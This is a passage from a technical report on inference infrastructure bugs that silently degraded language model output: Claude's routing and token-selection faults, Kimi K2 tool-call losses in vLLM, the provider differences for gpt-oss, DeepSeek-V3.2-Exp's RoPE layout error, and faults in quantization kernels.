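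From 25 August the three bugs overlapped, producing different symptoms on different models at different rates. Together, the complaints looked like random variation and didn't point to any single cause. They rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the rise with that day's load-balancing change.

Privacy controls slowed the investigation further. They limit how and when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the exchange they needed to reproduce a bug. Even a full transcript might not have been enough to reproduce the token selector bug, because it depended on the batch size and the surrounding operations, which a transcript doesn't record. A log of each request's server type, chip, software version and batch size would help with such cases and needn't contain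 any of the user's text.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic fixed the bugs and developed evaluations that more reliably tell working implementations from broken ones. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which could have exposed the misrouting. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, and said it would build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

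InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a software developer who thought this relied too much on evaluations. He noted that the published test for the compiler bug only prints its results, and asked why there were apparently no unit tests, which automatically check a small piece of code against a known answer. A few published snippets don't show what tests Anthropic has, but the criticism is fair in principle, because routing and token selection have right answers. A test can require that short requests never reach the long-context servers, and that approximate top-k always returns the largest value. Neither rule requires judging the quality of a text, and both are much stricter than the size checks that let bugs through in Transformers.

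A unit test of the token selector alone might have missed the compiler bug, because the failure depended on batch size and neighbouring operations. A reliable test would have to run the complete compiled program on TPUs, at the batch sizes used in service. Anthropic would need to repeat it for each model and adapt it to each kind of chip. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, whom InfoQ also quotes, wondered whether the flexibility of using three hardware platforms justified the effect on development speed and customers' experience.

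### The suspicion of deliberate cuts

Many users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose. The Decoder reports theories that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had switched to less reliable quantized versions. In a blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), one customer pointed out that the decline overlapped with new usage limits on 28 August, and called on Anthropic to prove that the two were unrelated by publishing its change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

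The postmortem met some of the customer's demands by giving routing percentages and most of the dates, but it didn't include a full change log or the share of requests affected by the corrupted tokens or the faulty selector. The same customer complained that Opus 4.1 had lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. Anthropic was still investigating reports about that model on 9 September, but the only Opus 4.1 fault it confirmed was the corruption of 25 to 28 August, and a single document isn't enough to show whether there was another.

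The coincidence with the usage limits is weak evidence of a deliberate cut, because the misrouting began more than three weeks before the limits. The symptoms don't fit well either, since putting Thai words in English answers wouldn't save computing power.

Efficiency did play a part, however. The corrupted tokens came from an optimization for speed, and Anthropic had adopted approximate top-k because it was faster. In its August notice, which IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces, the company said that it often makes changes to improve efficiency. Such changes can lower quality unintentionally. The suspicion that Anthropic was lowering quality on purpose returned in April 2026, as Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported, over problems that turned out to come from the Claude Code software around the models. Anthropic denies any such intent, but customers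 who see only Claude's replies cannot check this.

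## Kimi K2: malformed prompts and lost tool calls

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model and compare it with the developer's own service. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a reputation for calling tools well. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce this performance on vLLM 0.11.0 with Moonshot's 4,000 test requests. In a run of these requests, Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The engineer's copy made 218 valid calls and 30 invalid ones.

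Most of the missing calls had turned into ordinary text. The model wrote text and stopped on 3,705 requests, compared with 2,679 on Moonshot's service. Yet 3,997 requests returned a result, the same number as after the engineer fixed the problem, so an operator who monitored only the number of completed requests would have seen no difference.

### Three faults around the model

| Fault | What vLLM produced or received | What the correct text looks like |
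|---|---|---|
| Dropped argument | A prompt that ends right after the user's message | The same prompt, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "assistant" and a marker that closes the role name |
| Empty message | An earlier assistant turn that begins with `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, followed by the marker for tool calls | The same turn, beginning directly with the marker for tool calls |
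| Irregular call ID | `search:2` | `functions.search:2` |

The first fault caused most of the losses. Chat templates take an argument, `add_generation_prompt`, that adds the opening of the assistant's turn to the end of the prompt. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template function only the arguments it declares by name. Kimi K2's function accepted `add_generation_prompt` through `**kwargs`, Python's catch-all for undeclared arguments, so vLLM dropped the argument without a warning. The model then continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a structured reply, which would harm ordinary chat as well as tool calls.

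The engineer found the cause by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text, which eliminated most of the failures. Moonshot then declared the argument in the configuration file that comes with the weights, and the engineer submitted a change that lets vLLM pass standard template arguments through the catch-all parameter.

The engineer considers vLLM's filter a deliberate security choice, not a bug, and Moonshot's function was valid Python. Together, though, they caused a silent fault, because the model received a different prompt from the one its template should have produced. vLLM could have kept the filter and logged a warning whenever it dropped an argument.

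The second fault affected conversations with earlier tool calls. When a model calls a tool without writing anything to the user, the application may record an assistant message with empty text. vLLM converted the empty string into a list containing one empty piece of text. Kimi's template could handle only strings, so it printed the list's Python notation into the prompt. The assistant then appeared to have written a scrap of code before calling the tool, which disturbed the model's next reply. A test with a single question would never trigger the fault. Moonshot changed the template to check whether it has received a string or a list.

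The third fault was in vLLM's tool-call parser. To get the tool's name from an ID such as `functions.search:2`, the parser split the ID at the dot and kept the second piece up to the colon. The model sometimes wrote `search:2` instead, which has no dot and therefore no second piece. This caused an internal error in the parser, and vLLM discarded the whole call, even if the rest was correct.

Moonshot's engineers explained that these irregular IDs often come from the conversation history. An application may include earlier calls from another system, with IDs such as `search:0`, and the model then copies that format. Moonshot's service converts all earlier IDs to the standard form before passing them to the model, and Moonshot recommends that other providers do the same. Fixing the two prompt faults also made irregular IDs less common, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser for the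 rest.

### What remained after the fixes

With the updated files, the number of valid calls rose from 218 to about 1,000, still more than a fifth below Moonshot's 1,286. The engineer gives 971 in the text and 1,007 in the table of final results. The error counts also differ, at 316 and 318, so the figures may come from two separate runs.

The model no longer made too few tool calls. In the run with 1,007 valid calls, it attempted 1,325, slightly more than on Moonshot's service, but 318 failed validation. The engineer found that the model sometimes called a tool that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned only earlier in the conversation.

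Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer. It uses constrained decoding, which blocks any token that doesn't fit one of the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time, but the Kimi team was working with its developers to add one.

An engine can give the model the right prompt, compute every logit correctly and still return a call to a missing tool, because the model's weights produce it. Such a call therefore isn't evidence of an engine fault. The engineer doesn't say how many of the 318 errors were calls to missing tools, so some may have had other causes.

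Part of the fix is in files that come with the weights, so an operator who updates vLLM but keeps an old download of Kimi K2 will still have the template that prints the list. The engineer therefore advises using a copy of the model that includes the template update.

### How Moonshot scores other providers

The 4,000 requests are part of the K2 Vendor Verifier, an open-source test from Moonshot. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that K2 performed inconsistently across providers and that customers had no easy way to check this.

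The verifier replays stored conversations to a provider and compares the results with those from Moonshot's service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which documents a version of the verifier in an evaluation toolkit, describes 2,000 published conversations for K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of the model. These are half of the full set and average about 4,300 characters. In one, a user shares text from screenshots of a shopping app, and the model has tools for searching the web and fetching pages. Moonshot's service replied without using either tool, so a tool call from another provider counts as a false alarm.

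The first score measures whether the provider calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot. Let TP be the number of requests on which both call a tool, FP the number on which only the provider does, and FN the number on which only Moonshot does. Precision P, recall R and the F1 score are

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

After the fixes, the engineer's copy had a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%, which gives an F1 of 83.57%.

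The second score, schema accuracy, is the share of the provider's tool calls that pass validation against the tool descriptions in the request. It was 76% for the repaired setup (1,007 of 1,325 calls) and 88% before the repair (218 of 248), so the broken setup would have looked better on schema accuracy alone. Its F1, however, could not have exceeded 32%, because it made only 248 calls against Moonshot's 1,286.

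Neither score measures whether a tool call makes sense. A model can get a perfect score on both if its calls are validly formatted, even if it searches for the wrong thing or picks a different tool from the one Moonshot's deployment picks.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025. Schema accuracy was 100% for Moonshot's service and Fireworks, 96.46% for NovitaAI, 85.76% for Google Vertex, 84.63% for Together and 83.05% for Chutes. Moonshot considers an F1 score above 73% acceptable. NovitaAI fell just below this at 72.22%, and Chutes scored 68.10%.

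The F1 threshold is low because Moonshot ran the test at a temperature of 1.0, where chance affects the decision to call a tool. When Moonshot tested its own service repeatedly, the average F1 was 76%. If two runs each call a tool on about 1,960 of 4,000 requests, an F1 of 76% means that on nearly a quarter of all requests, one run calls a tool and the other doesn't.

The useful range of F1 scores is also narrower than 0 to 100%. Moonshot's service called a tool on about 49% of requests, so a provider that called one on every request would have a recall of 100%, a precision of about 49% and an F1 of about 66%. Chutes scored 68.10%, only about two points higher.

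Gaps had been wider for the original K2. Durner cites a shortfall of up to 38.45 percentage points on the similarity measure used at the time, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*. Customers noticed some failures without any verifier. In *Groq kimi k2 tool call issues*, a thread on the provider Groq's forum, an early user reports that everything ran smoothly one night but many tool calls failed the next morning. According to one reply, Groq was adding many optimizations, and according to a later one, it had rolled out several fixes.

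### Six tests for later Kimi models

Providers can get other things wrong besides tool calls. After releasing K2 Thinking, Moonshot kept receiving reports of odd benchmark scores and traced a significant share of them to wrong sampling settings. It enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for thinking mode on its own service, then found that many third-party services still scored differently from its own.

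In April 2026 the company released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, together with the model Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six parts:

| Test | Task | Fault it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Requests with permitted and forbidden settings | A service that doesn't enforce the required sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, in about five minutes | A broken image pipeline |
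| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics with very long answers | KV cache bugs and quantization losses that short tests miss |
| K2VV ToolCall | The tool-call test described above | Missed, unwanted or malformed tool calls |
| SWE-Bench | Repairing real software | Failures across a full programming task |

A provider must pass pre-verification before the other tests begin. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a version that sends eleven requests for each configuration, each asking the model to say "OK". One request leaves the settings out, five use a standard value and five use a wrong one. The service must reject the wrong values with an error. If it accepts a bad temperature, the customer gets worse answers and no explanation. A provider could still pass while sampling at the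 wrong temperature internally, because the test checks only whether each request is accepted.

Kimi ran the full set one test after another on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each, which took about 15 hours. A provider could run it before launching a model, but probably not after every small change to its engine. The settings probes take almost no computing time. Outsiders can't run the whole set, because Kimi hasn't released the SWE-Bench part, which depends on a sandbox.

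Kimi published target scores from its own service, including 98.4% on AIME 2025 and 91.0% on OCRBench. It also promised to publish a leaderboard of providers, give them early access to new models, and help fix bugs in the inference engines vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers.

### The same gpt-oss weights at different providers

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, had similar problems. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, gave each provider the AIME 2025 problems 32 times with reasoning effort set to "high". Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduces the median scores from mid-August and from 20 August, after some providers had made repairs:

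| Provider | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

The test has 30 problems, so Parasail's gap amounts to one problem and may be due to chance. Azure scored lower because, as Microsoft's Lucas Pickup confirmed, it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning_effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. As with Kimi K2's missing argument, the engine discarded a setting and returned a normal-looking answer. CompactifAI probably scored low because it sells heavily compressed models, although it advertises that they keep their original accuracy.

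OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* explains why gpt-oss is hard to run on engines written for other models. Providers have to convert each conversation into OpenAI's harmony format, and a wrong conversion at least harms tool calling. The model can also call tools in the middle of its reasoning, so the service has to return that reasoning and let the application send it back with the tool's result. The main weights are in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that was still fairly new and required changes to existing code.

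OpenAI published a compatibility test that checks whether a service calls the right tool and returns data in the right shape. A good result is no invalid requests and scores above 90% on both pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed). OpenAI describes it as a smoke test (a quick check for major problems) and recommends also running full benchmarks.

The differences remained a year later. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that gives equal weight to tool calling, scientific reasoning and recall from long texts, and expresses each provider's score as a percentage of a reference's. On the tool-calling test, some gpt-oss-120b services scored 22%, while the reference scored 37%. If such a service matched the reference on the other two tests, its overall score would be only about 86%.

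Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* shows that by autumn 2026, providers' overall scores ranged from 78% of the reference at Google Vertex to 104% at Amazon Bedrock, with Together at 81%. Scores for Kimi K3, a model from July 2026, varied less between providers. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* lists Databricks lowest at 93% and Parasail highest at 102%, with Kimi's own service at 100%. We can't tell from the index whether Moonshot's verifiers helped, because K3 is a different model and the index includes no earlier Kimi results.

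### Whether the developer's own service is a fair standard

Moonshot's verifiers use its own service as the reference, but besides running the weights, that service rewrites call IDs, blocks tools that the request doesn't offer and rejects unsuitable settings. A provider that runs the published weights perfectly on an ordinary engine could score below 100% on schema accuracy, and would fail pre-verification if its engine doesn't restrict temperature. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is grading its competitors, and its newsletter about the verifier promotes its own service.

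This objection matters less to customers. Someone who chose Kimi K2 for its behavior on Moonshot's service wants the same reliability elsewhere, whether it comes from the weights or from a safeguard. Providers can also copy the safeguards, and rewriting call IDs takes little code.

The objection matters more for diagnosis, because low schema accuracy can mean either that the engine is faulty or that it merely lacks an Enforcer. F1 is a better guide, since blocking undeclared tools mainly affects which tool the model names, not whether it calls one. Checking the rejected calls by hand would also help. Calls to undeclared tools point to a missing Enforcer, while correct calls that the parser discarded point to a fault in the engine.

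Published benchmark scores are also a questionable standard. Kimi K2.5's official SWE-bench scores differ from those measured through a provider's API, and Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* attributes part of the difference to Kimi's custom test software. Fireworks AI also believes OpenAI under-reported gpt-oss's tool-calling scores by 5 to 10%, possibly because of faults that Fireworks later fixed. Fireworks sells both models, so it has an interest in these explanations. However, a user independently reported in *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a discussion on gpt-oss-120b's Hugging Face page, that the published template departed from OpenAI's specification, mostly around tool calling.

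Artificial Analysis runs the official weights itself as the reference, instead of relying on the developer's service. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, it follows the settings recommended by the developer and the engine's makers, typically uses vLLM or SGLang, and publishes the engine version and main launch options. Others can repeat this setup, and it contains no hidden safeguards. But it can contain bugs, and the comparison would miss any that a provider shares. DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above the reference for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which could be due to chance, a safeguard on DeepSeek's side or a small fault in the reference.

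## DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and ChatGPT: wrong arithmetic with the right weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental open-weight model, on 29 September 2025. The weights were correct, but DeepSeek's reference code for running them had an error in the calculation that encodes word order. Engines that followed the code had the same error, which DeepSeek disclosed seven weeks after the release.

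### How rotation encodes position

A model calculates how much one token should draw on an earlier one by comparing two lists of numbers, a query from the current token and a key from the earlier token. It multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products to get the dot product. This total is high when the earlier token is relevant, but it doesn't reflect word order. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) adds the order by rotating queries and keys before the comparison. *Translution* (2025) credits the method to RoFormer, a model by Su and colleagues.

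RoPE splits each list into pairs of entries, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and turns it by an angle that grows with the token's position. At position m, a pair (a, b) with rotation speed θ becomes

$$(a\cos m\theta - b\sin m\theta,\;\; a\sin m\theta + b\cos m\theta)$$

Rotating the query and the key by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the difference between their angles affects the attention score. That difference depends on how far apart the two tokens are, not on where they appear in the text.

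Each pair turns at its own speed. With d entries, the speed of pair i is usually B^(−2i/d) radians per position, where B is a constant that *RAP* (2026) puts at 10,000 to 1,000,000 for many models. With four entries and a B of 10,000, the two pairs turn at 1 and 0.01 radians per position.

Developers pair the entries in two ways. In a list of four, the interleaved layout pairs neighbours, (0,1) and (2,3), while the non-interleaved layout pairs entries half a list apart, (0,2) and (1,3). Llama-style models use the non-interleaved layout, and the main attention of DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses the interleaved one (Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler, *Leyline*, 2026). Neither is better, but the weights and the rotation code must follow the same convention (*Position Encoding in Transformers*, 2026). If they don't, the engine raises no error, because the list has the same length either way.

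Suppose a query and a key are both (0, 1, 0, 0), with the key at position 0 and the query at position 3. In the interleaved layout, the 1 belongs to the fast pair and turns by 3 radians. The query becomes about (−0.14, −0.99, 0, 0), and its dot product with the key is −0.99. In the non-interleaved layout, the 1 belongs to the slow pair and turns by only 0.03 radians. The query becomes about (0, 1.00, 0, 0.03), and the score is 1.00. Other distances give these scores:

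| Distance | Interleaved | Non-interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 314 | 0.99 | −1.00 |

At distance 0 the layouts give the same score, because the query and the key rotate by the same angle. At other distances the wrong layout can make a score too low or too high, so it changes the ranking of earlier tokens instead of only lowering the scores of distant ones.

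### The error in DeepSeek's indexer

In every layer, V3.2-Exp needs the interleaved layout for its main attention, called MLA (multi-head latent attention), and the non-interleaved layout for a smaller component called the lightning indexer.

The indexer saves computing time on long texts by choosing which earlier tokens the main attention will look at. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), defines the indexer's score for an earlier token s, seen from the current token t, as

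$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

The indexer has several heads, each with its own query q and weight w, and all the heads share one key k per earlier token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or one in 64 when the context is 128K tokens long.

The demo code applied the interleaved layout to the indexer too. In the example above, a head that should have scored the token three positions back as 1 would have scored it as 0. The rotated part of a real indexer vector has 64 entries, and under the wrong layout only the first and last rotate at the correct speed. With B = 10,000, the 32nd entry should be among the slowest but rotates 100 times too fast.

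On 17 November 2025, DeepSeek added a notice to the model's Hugging Face page describing the discrepancy and warning that it could have degraded performance. The fix let the rotation function use either layout and set the indexer to use the non-interleaved one. According to Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *Why DeepSeek‑V3.2‑Exp Lost Performance*, the fix took about a dozen lines of code and did not change the weights.

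### Why the text stayed fluent

When the indexer has 2,048 or fewer tokens to choose from, it selects all of them, so wrong scores make no difference. By default, SGLang skips sparse selection when it processes a prompt shorter than that. Most casual questions to a chatbot would therefore have got normal answers.

On longer texts, the fault affected only which tokens the indexer selected. The main attention still used the right layout and read the correct content from those tokens. Nearby tokens, which matter most for grammar, also tended to keep roughly the right scores. With a B of 10,000, three quarters of the pairs turn by at most 0.1 radians per token, so the two layouts differ little over a few tokens. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives default sizes of 128 entries for an indexer vector and 64 for the part that rotates, so the other half could still match tokens by content.

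The harm grows with the length of the text because, over a longer distance, more pairs have turned far enough for the layouts to give different results, and because more tokens compete for the 2,048 places. Even a random ranking would keep any given token half the time in a text of 4,096 tokens, but less than 2% of the time at 128K tokens. Each layer has its own indexer, so a token dropped in one layer may still be kept in another. If too many layers drop the sentence that holds the answer, the model writes a fluent reply without it, much as a weaker model would.

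Ma and colleagues ran into the same problem in a kernel that moves stored keys to new positions after an application deletes part of a conversation. Their kernel multiplied each entry by the right cosine but computed the sine term from the wrong partner entry. The sine of a small angle is close to zero, so the error was barely noticeable for small moves and grew with larger ones. A single test with a small move could have missed it. In their tests, the repaired kernel matched a full recomputation bit for bit on moves of 1, 21, 48, 76, 512 and 2,000 positions.

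Other RoPE faults do more damage because they affect the main attention. In *Irminsul* (2026), a bug made a program silently default to a B of 10,000 when the model needed a different value. The most likely next token then matched the expected one 12.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% at the model's own speeds. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes a loading bug that set all the speeds to zero, so the model ran with no information about word order.

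Some changes to the indexer's arithmetic are harmless. The demo code multiplies queries and keys by a fixed matrix, called a Hadamard transform, before scoring. Hugging Face's version omits this step because multiplying both by the same matrix doesn't change their dot product. vLLM's developers also dropped it after they saw no effect on accuracy. Harmless differences from the reference code like this one make it harder to spot the differences that matter.

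### What Baidu measured

DeepSeek gave no figure for the loss. The available numbers come from Baidu, which deployed the model on its Qianfan platform on 8 October 2025 and compared it with V3.1-Terminus, the model that V3.2-Exp builds on:

| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp before the fix | V3.2-Exp after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 59.2 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
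| RULER, one retrieval task at 128K tokens | 81.25% | 12.5% | 100% |

The RULER task asks the model to retrieve one item hidden among many similar ones in a long text, so success depends heavily on the indexer. Baidu's sample may have been small, since 12.5% and 81.25% match 2 and 13 correct answers out of 16. Even with a sample of 16, a rise from 2 correct answers to 16 would be far too large to be chance, although the fixed model's lead over V3.1-Terminus might be. The drop on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, is also unlikely to be due to chance. The fault probably hurt the programming agent because it accumulates a long history of files and commands.

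These are one company's results from its own platform. Baidu published no scores for short tasks and no pre-fix scores at other text lengths, so we don't know the length at which the harm began. hlu1 (2025), in *[Deepseek V3.2] Change indexer weights_proj to fp32*, points out that besides changing the layout, DeepSeek's update raised the precision of one part of the indexer from BF16 to FP32. Baidu mentions only the layout, and better rounding alone is unlikely to explain a jump from 12.5% to 100%.

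DeepSeek's own results had shown no such loss. In them, V3.2-Exp scored 67.8 on SWE-bench Verified and V3.1-Terminus scored 68.4. In an outside test of reasoning over long texts, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* cites, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek's own service used the right layout and only the published demo was wrong. The two models also had nearly equal ratings on 10 November in ChatbotArena, where people vote for the better of two replies. Those ratings are weaker evidence that the service was free of the fault, because voters can miss a problem that appears only in long texts.

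### Which engines had the same error

SGLang had the RoPE problem. The change by hlu1, dated the day of DeepSeek's notice, refers to a separate SGLang change that had just fixed it. Baidu says it contributed a patch to SGLang as well, under a different number, so there may have been more than one fix.

The evidence for vLLM is less direct. Baidu got poor results with both SGLang and vLLM, which suggests that vLLM had the error too. vLLM's developers had announced support for the model on release day, while they were still checking its accuracy. They had matched the expected scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) with an earlier version of the weights. But GSM8K problems and their solutions are usually too short for the indexer to leave anything out, so a good score there couldn't show that the indexer worked. The developers also recommended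 testing long inputs and comparing the results with V3.1-Terminus. Baidu noticed the loss through a comparison of this kind.

NVIDIA's documentation for its version specifies the non-interleaved layout and describes the code as based on DeepSeek's training implementation. The training code is a better guide than a demo because it determined the layout used to train the weights.

vLLM's port for Huawei's Ascend chips fixed the layout, but a later change accidentally deleted the corrected line and brought the fault back. rjg-lyh (2026), in *[bugfix][accuracy] Fix ds indexer accuracy problem caused by k rope*, restored the line in a change that the project merged on 18 March 2026, four months after DeepSeek's notice. A test that compared indexer scores at a distance of a few hundred tokens would have failed as soon as the line was deleted.

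### ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024

Wrong arithmetic had a much more visible effect on ChatGPT on 20 February 2024. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) describes replies with made-up words and incomplete sentences, and users posted screenshots of these replies.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the incident to an optimization that introduced a bug in how the model chooses tokens. OpenAI explained that the model picked slightly wrong token numbers because inference kernels gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. Neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words, so a small numerical error can turn a sentence into nonsense.

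OpenAI didn't say how many users got bad replies or which kernels and configurations were involved, so it is unclear whether the kernels produced wrong logits or selected the wrong tokens from correct ones. The incident resembles the bug in Claude's token selector, which also followed a change to optimized code and appeared only under certain conditions.

OpenAI's status page lists the first notice at 11:40 p.m. on 20 February and reports the problem as identified seven minutes later. The page shows no time zone, but Gizmodo puts the same notice at 6:40 p.m. Eastern Time, so the times appear to be in UTC. The status page lists ChatGPT as working normally at 7:14 a.m., about seven and a half hours after the first notice, but Gizmodo gives the time as 11:14 a.m. Eastern, more than sixteen hours after the notice.

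### Why one took hours and the other weeks

ChatGPT's users could recognise gibberish without a benchmark or a second model. Garbled text was also the most common sign of the wrong-output bugs that Liu and colleagues counted. The DeepSeek fault was harder to notice, because someone had to give the model a long text, know the right answer and have a comparable model's score.

OpenAI's users also remembered ChatGPT working properly, and the sudden change pointed engineers to whatever they had just deployed. The affected engines had run V3.2-Exp with the fault from the first day, so users had no earlier, correct behavior on those engines to compare against. V3.2-Exp was also an experimental model with a new method that, by design, ignores most of a long text, so worse performance on long texts could easily be mistaken for an effect of the method.

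Baidu saw the poor scores within nine days of the release, but another 40 days passed before DeepSeek's notice, so much of the difficulty was in finding the cause. Baidu changed the temperature and the number of steps its programming agent could take, but neither change helped. Switching engines is normally a good way to expose an engine fault, but here it misled the engineers because both engines produced the same low score, which suggested that the model was at fault. Two engines can share a fault if their developers worked from the same faulty example.

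OpenAI could end its incident by deploying a fix on its own servers. DeepSeek could correct only its demo. Each engine's developers then had to change their own code, and operators had to install the new version.

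## Quantization: expected loss and errors in the code

A correct copy of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp should have scored about as well as its predecessor, so a large gap meant that something was wrong. A quantized model is harder to judge because it loses some accuracy even when the engine computes everything correctly, so operators can mistake the effect of a bug in the quantization code for the expected loss. They accept the expected loss because quantization saves memory. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reports that going from 16 bits to 4 bits reduces the memory needed for a model with 14 billion weights from about 28 GB to 10 GB.

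### How scaled rounding works

Quantization replaces each weight w with a small integer q and a scale s, which a whole group of weights shares:

$$q_i = \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right),\ q_{\min},\ q_{\max}\right), \qquad \hat{w}_i = s\,q_i$$

The clip function keeps the integer within the format's range, which is −8 to 7 for signed 4-bit integers. Multiplying the integer by the scale gives ŵ, an approximation of the original weight.

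A scale of 0.1 turns the weights (0.70, −0.32, 0.10, 0.02) into the integers (7, −3, 1, 0), with the largest weight mapped to 7, the top of the range. These integers represent the weights (0.7, −0.3, 0.1, 0), so the smallest weight becomes 0. With inputs (1, 2, 1, 1), the original weights give 0.70 − 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.18, and the quantized weights give 0.1 × (7 − 6 + 1 + 0) = 0.20. The difference of 0.02 is expected loss, and correct code will reproduce it every time.

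Now suppose the kernel reads the scale of a neighbouring group, 0.05. The integers still add up to 2, but the result is 0.10 instead of the 0.20 that the quantized weights should give. A comparison with the original can't prove that this is a bug. Rounding can move each weight by up to half the scale, so with these inputs correct quantization could be off by as much as 0.25, and the faulty result is off by only 0.08. The bug becomes clear only when the result is compared with 0.20.

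Some engines also quantize activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. A label such as W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, while W8A8 means 8 bits for both. For W8A8 with integers, Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, gives the calculation as

$$Y = (AW^{\top})\cdot s_a s_w$$

Here A and W are the integer activations and weights. Each token has its own activation scale s_a, and each output channel has its own weight scale s_w.

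### Wrong scales and misplaced weights

In an earlier experiment, Chen accidentally created a clear case of wrong scales when he replaced the scales of an 8-bit Qwen3-1.7B with powers of two but kept the old integers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose by 157%. When he recomputed the integers to fit the new scales, it rose by only 0.32%, so the mismatch caused nearly all of the increase. The faulty file had the right size and format, and it contained nothing the engine could have used to detect the mismatch.

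Weights can also end up in the wrong order. Converters pack several low-bit integers into one number, such as eight 4-bit integers into 32 bits, and the kernel has to unpack them in the same order. A kernel that swapped the integers within each pair would read the example's (7, −3, 1, 0) as (−3, 7, 0, 1) and return 1.20 instead of 0.20.

SGLang's issue 10138 may be a related fault. An 8-bit version of Qwen3 produced incorrect output because the engine used the wrong size for an inner layer of the model's experts, the sub-networks that a mixture-of-experts model divides its tokens among. A kernel with the wrong size may read weights from the wrong place. Gu and colleagues measured an error ratio of 56.7 at the faulty component, compared with about 1 for correct code. Making the kernel's layout match the file's fixes both faults.

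*An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines 300 closed reports from seven libraries, most of which supply kernels to vLLM or SGLang. Incorrect results were the main symptom in 53 of the reports. A kernel written for particular shapes and layouts can return wrong numbers when the calling code breaks one of the kernel's unstated conditions, even if the library supports the operation. Gao and colleagues recommend checking these conditions explicitly and testing at the boundaries. They think current tests are often too weak to catch low-precision errors.

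### Totals with too few bits

A kernel multiplies pairs of small numbers and adds up the products, so the running total needs more bits than the factors. In the 8-bit model that Chen studied, the largest possible product is 128 × 127 = 16,256. A signed 16-bit total can't exceed 32,767, so a third product of that size could overflow it. A 32-bit total is safe for up to 132,104 products, and the longest sums in his tests had 12,288.

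In vLLM issue 33560, overflow lowered the accuracy of a Qwen3 model. Gu and colleagues trace the overflow to the Marlin kernel for NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format. Fixing this kind of fault requires changing the kernel, either to use a wider format for intermediate values or to rescale them earlier.

A floating-point sum can go wrong without overflowing, because a small number added to a large total can be lost to rounding. A BF16 sum that increases by one at a time stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. In vLLM issue 15393, a running sum in BF16 made the results of e5-mistral-7b-instruct, a text embedding model for search, differ from those of the reference implementation. Keeping the sum in FP32 fixes this.

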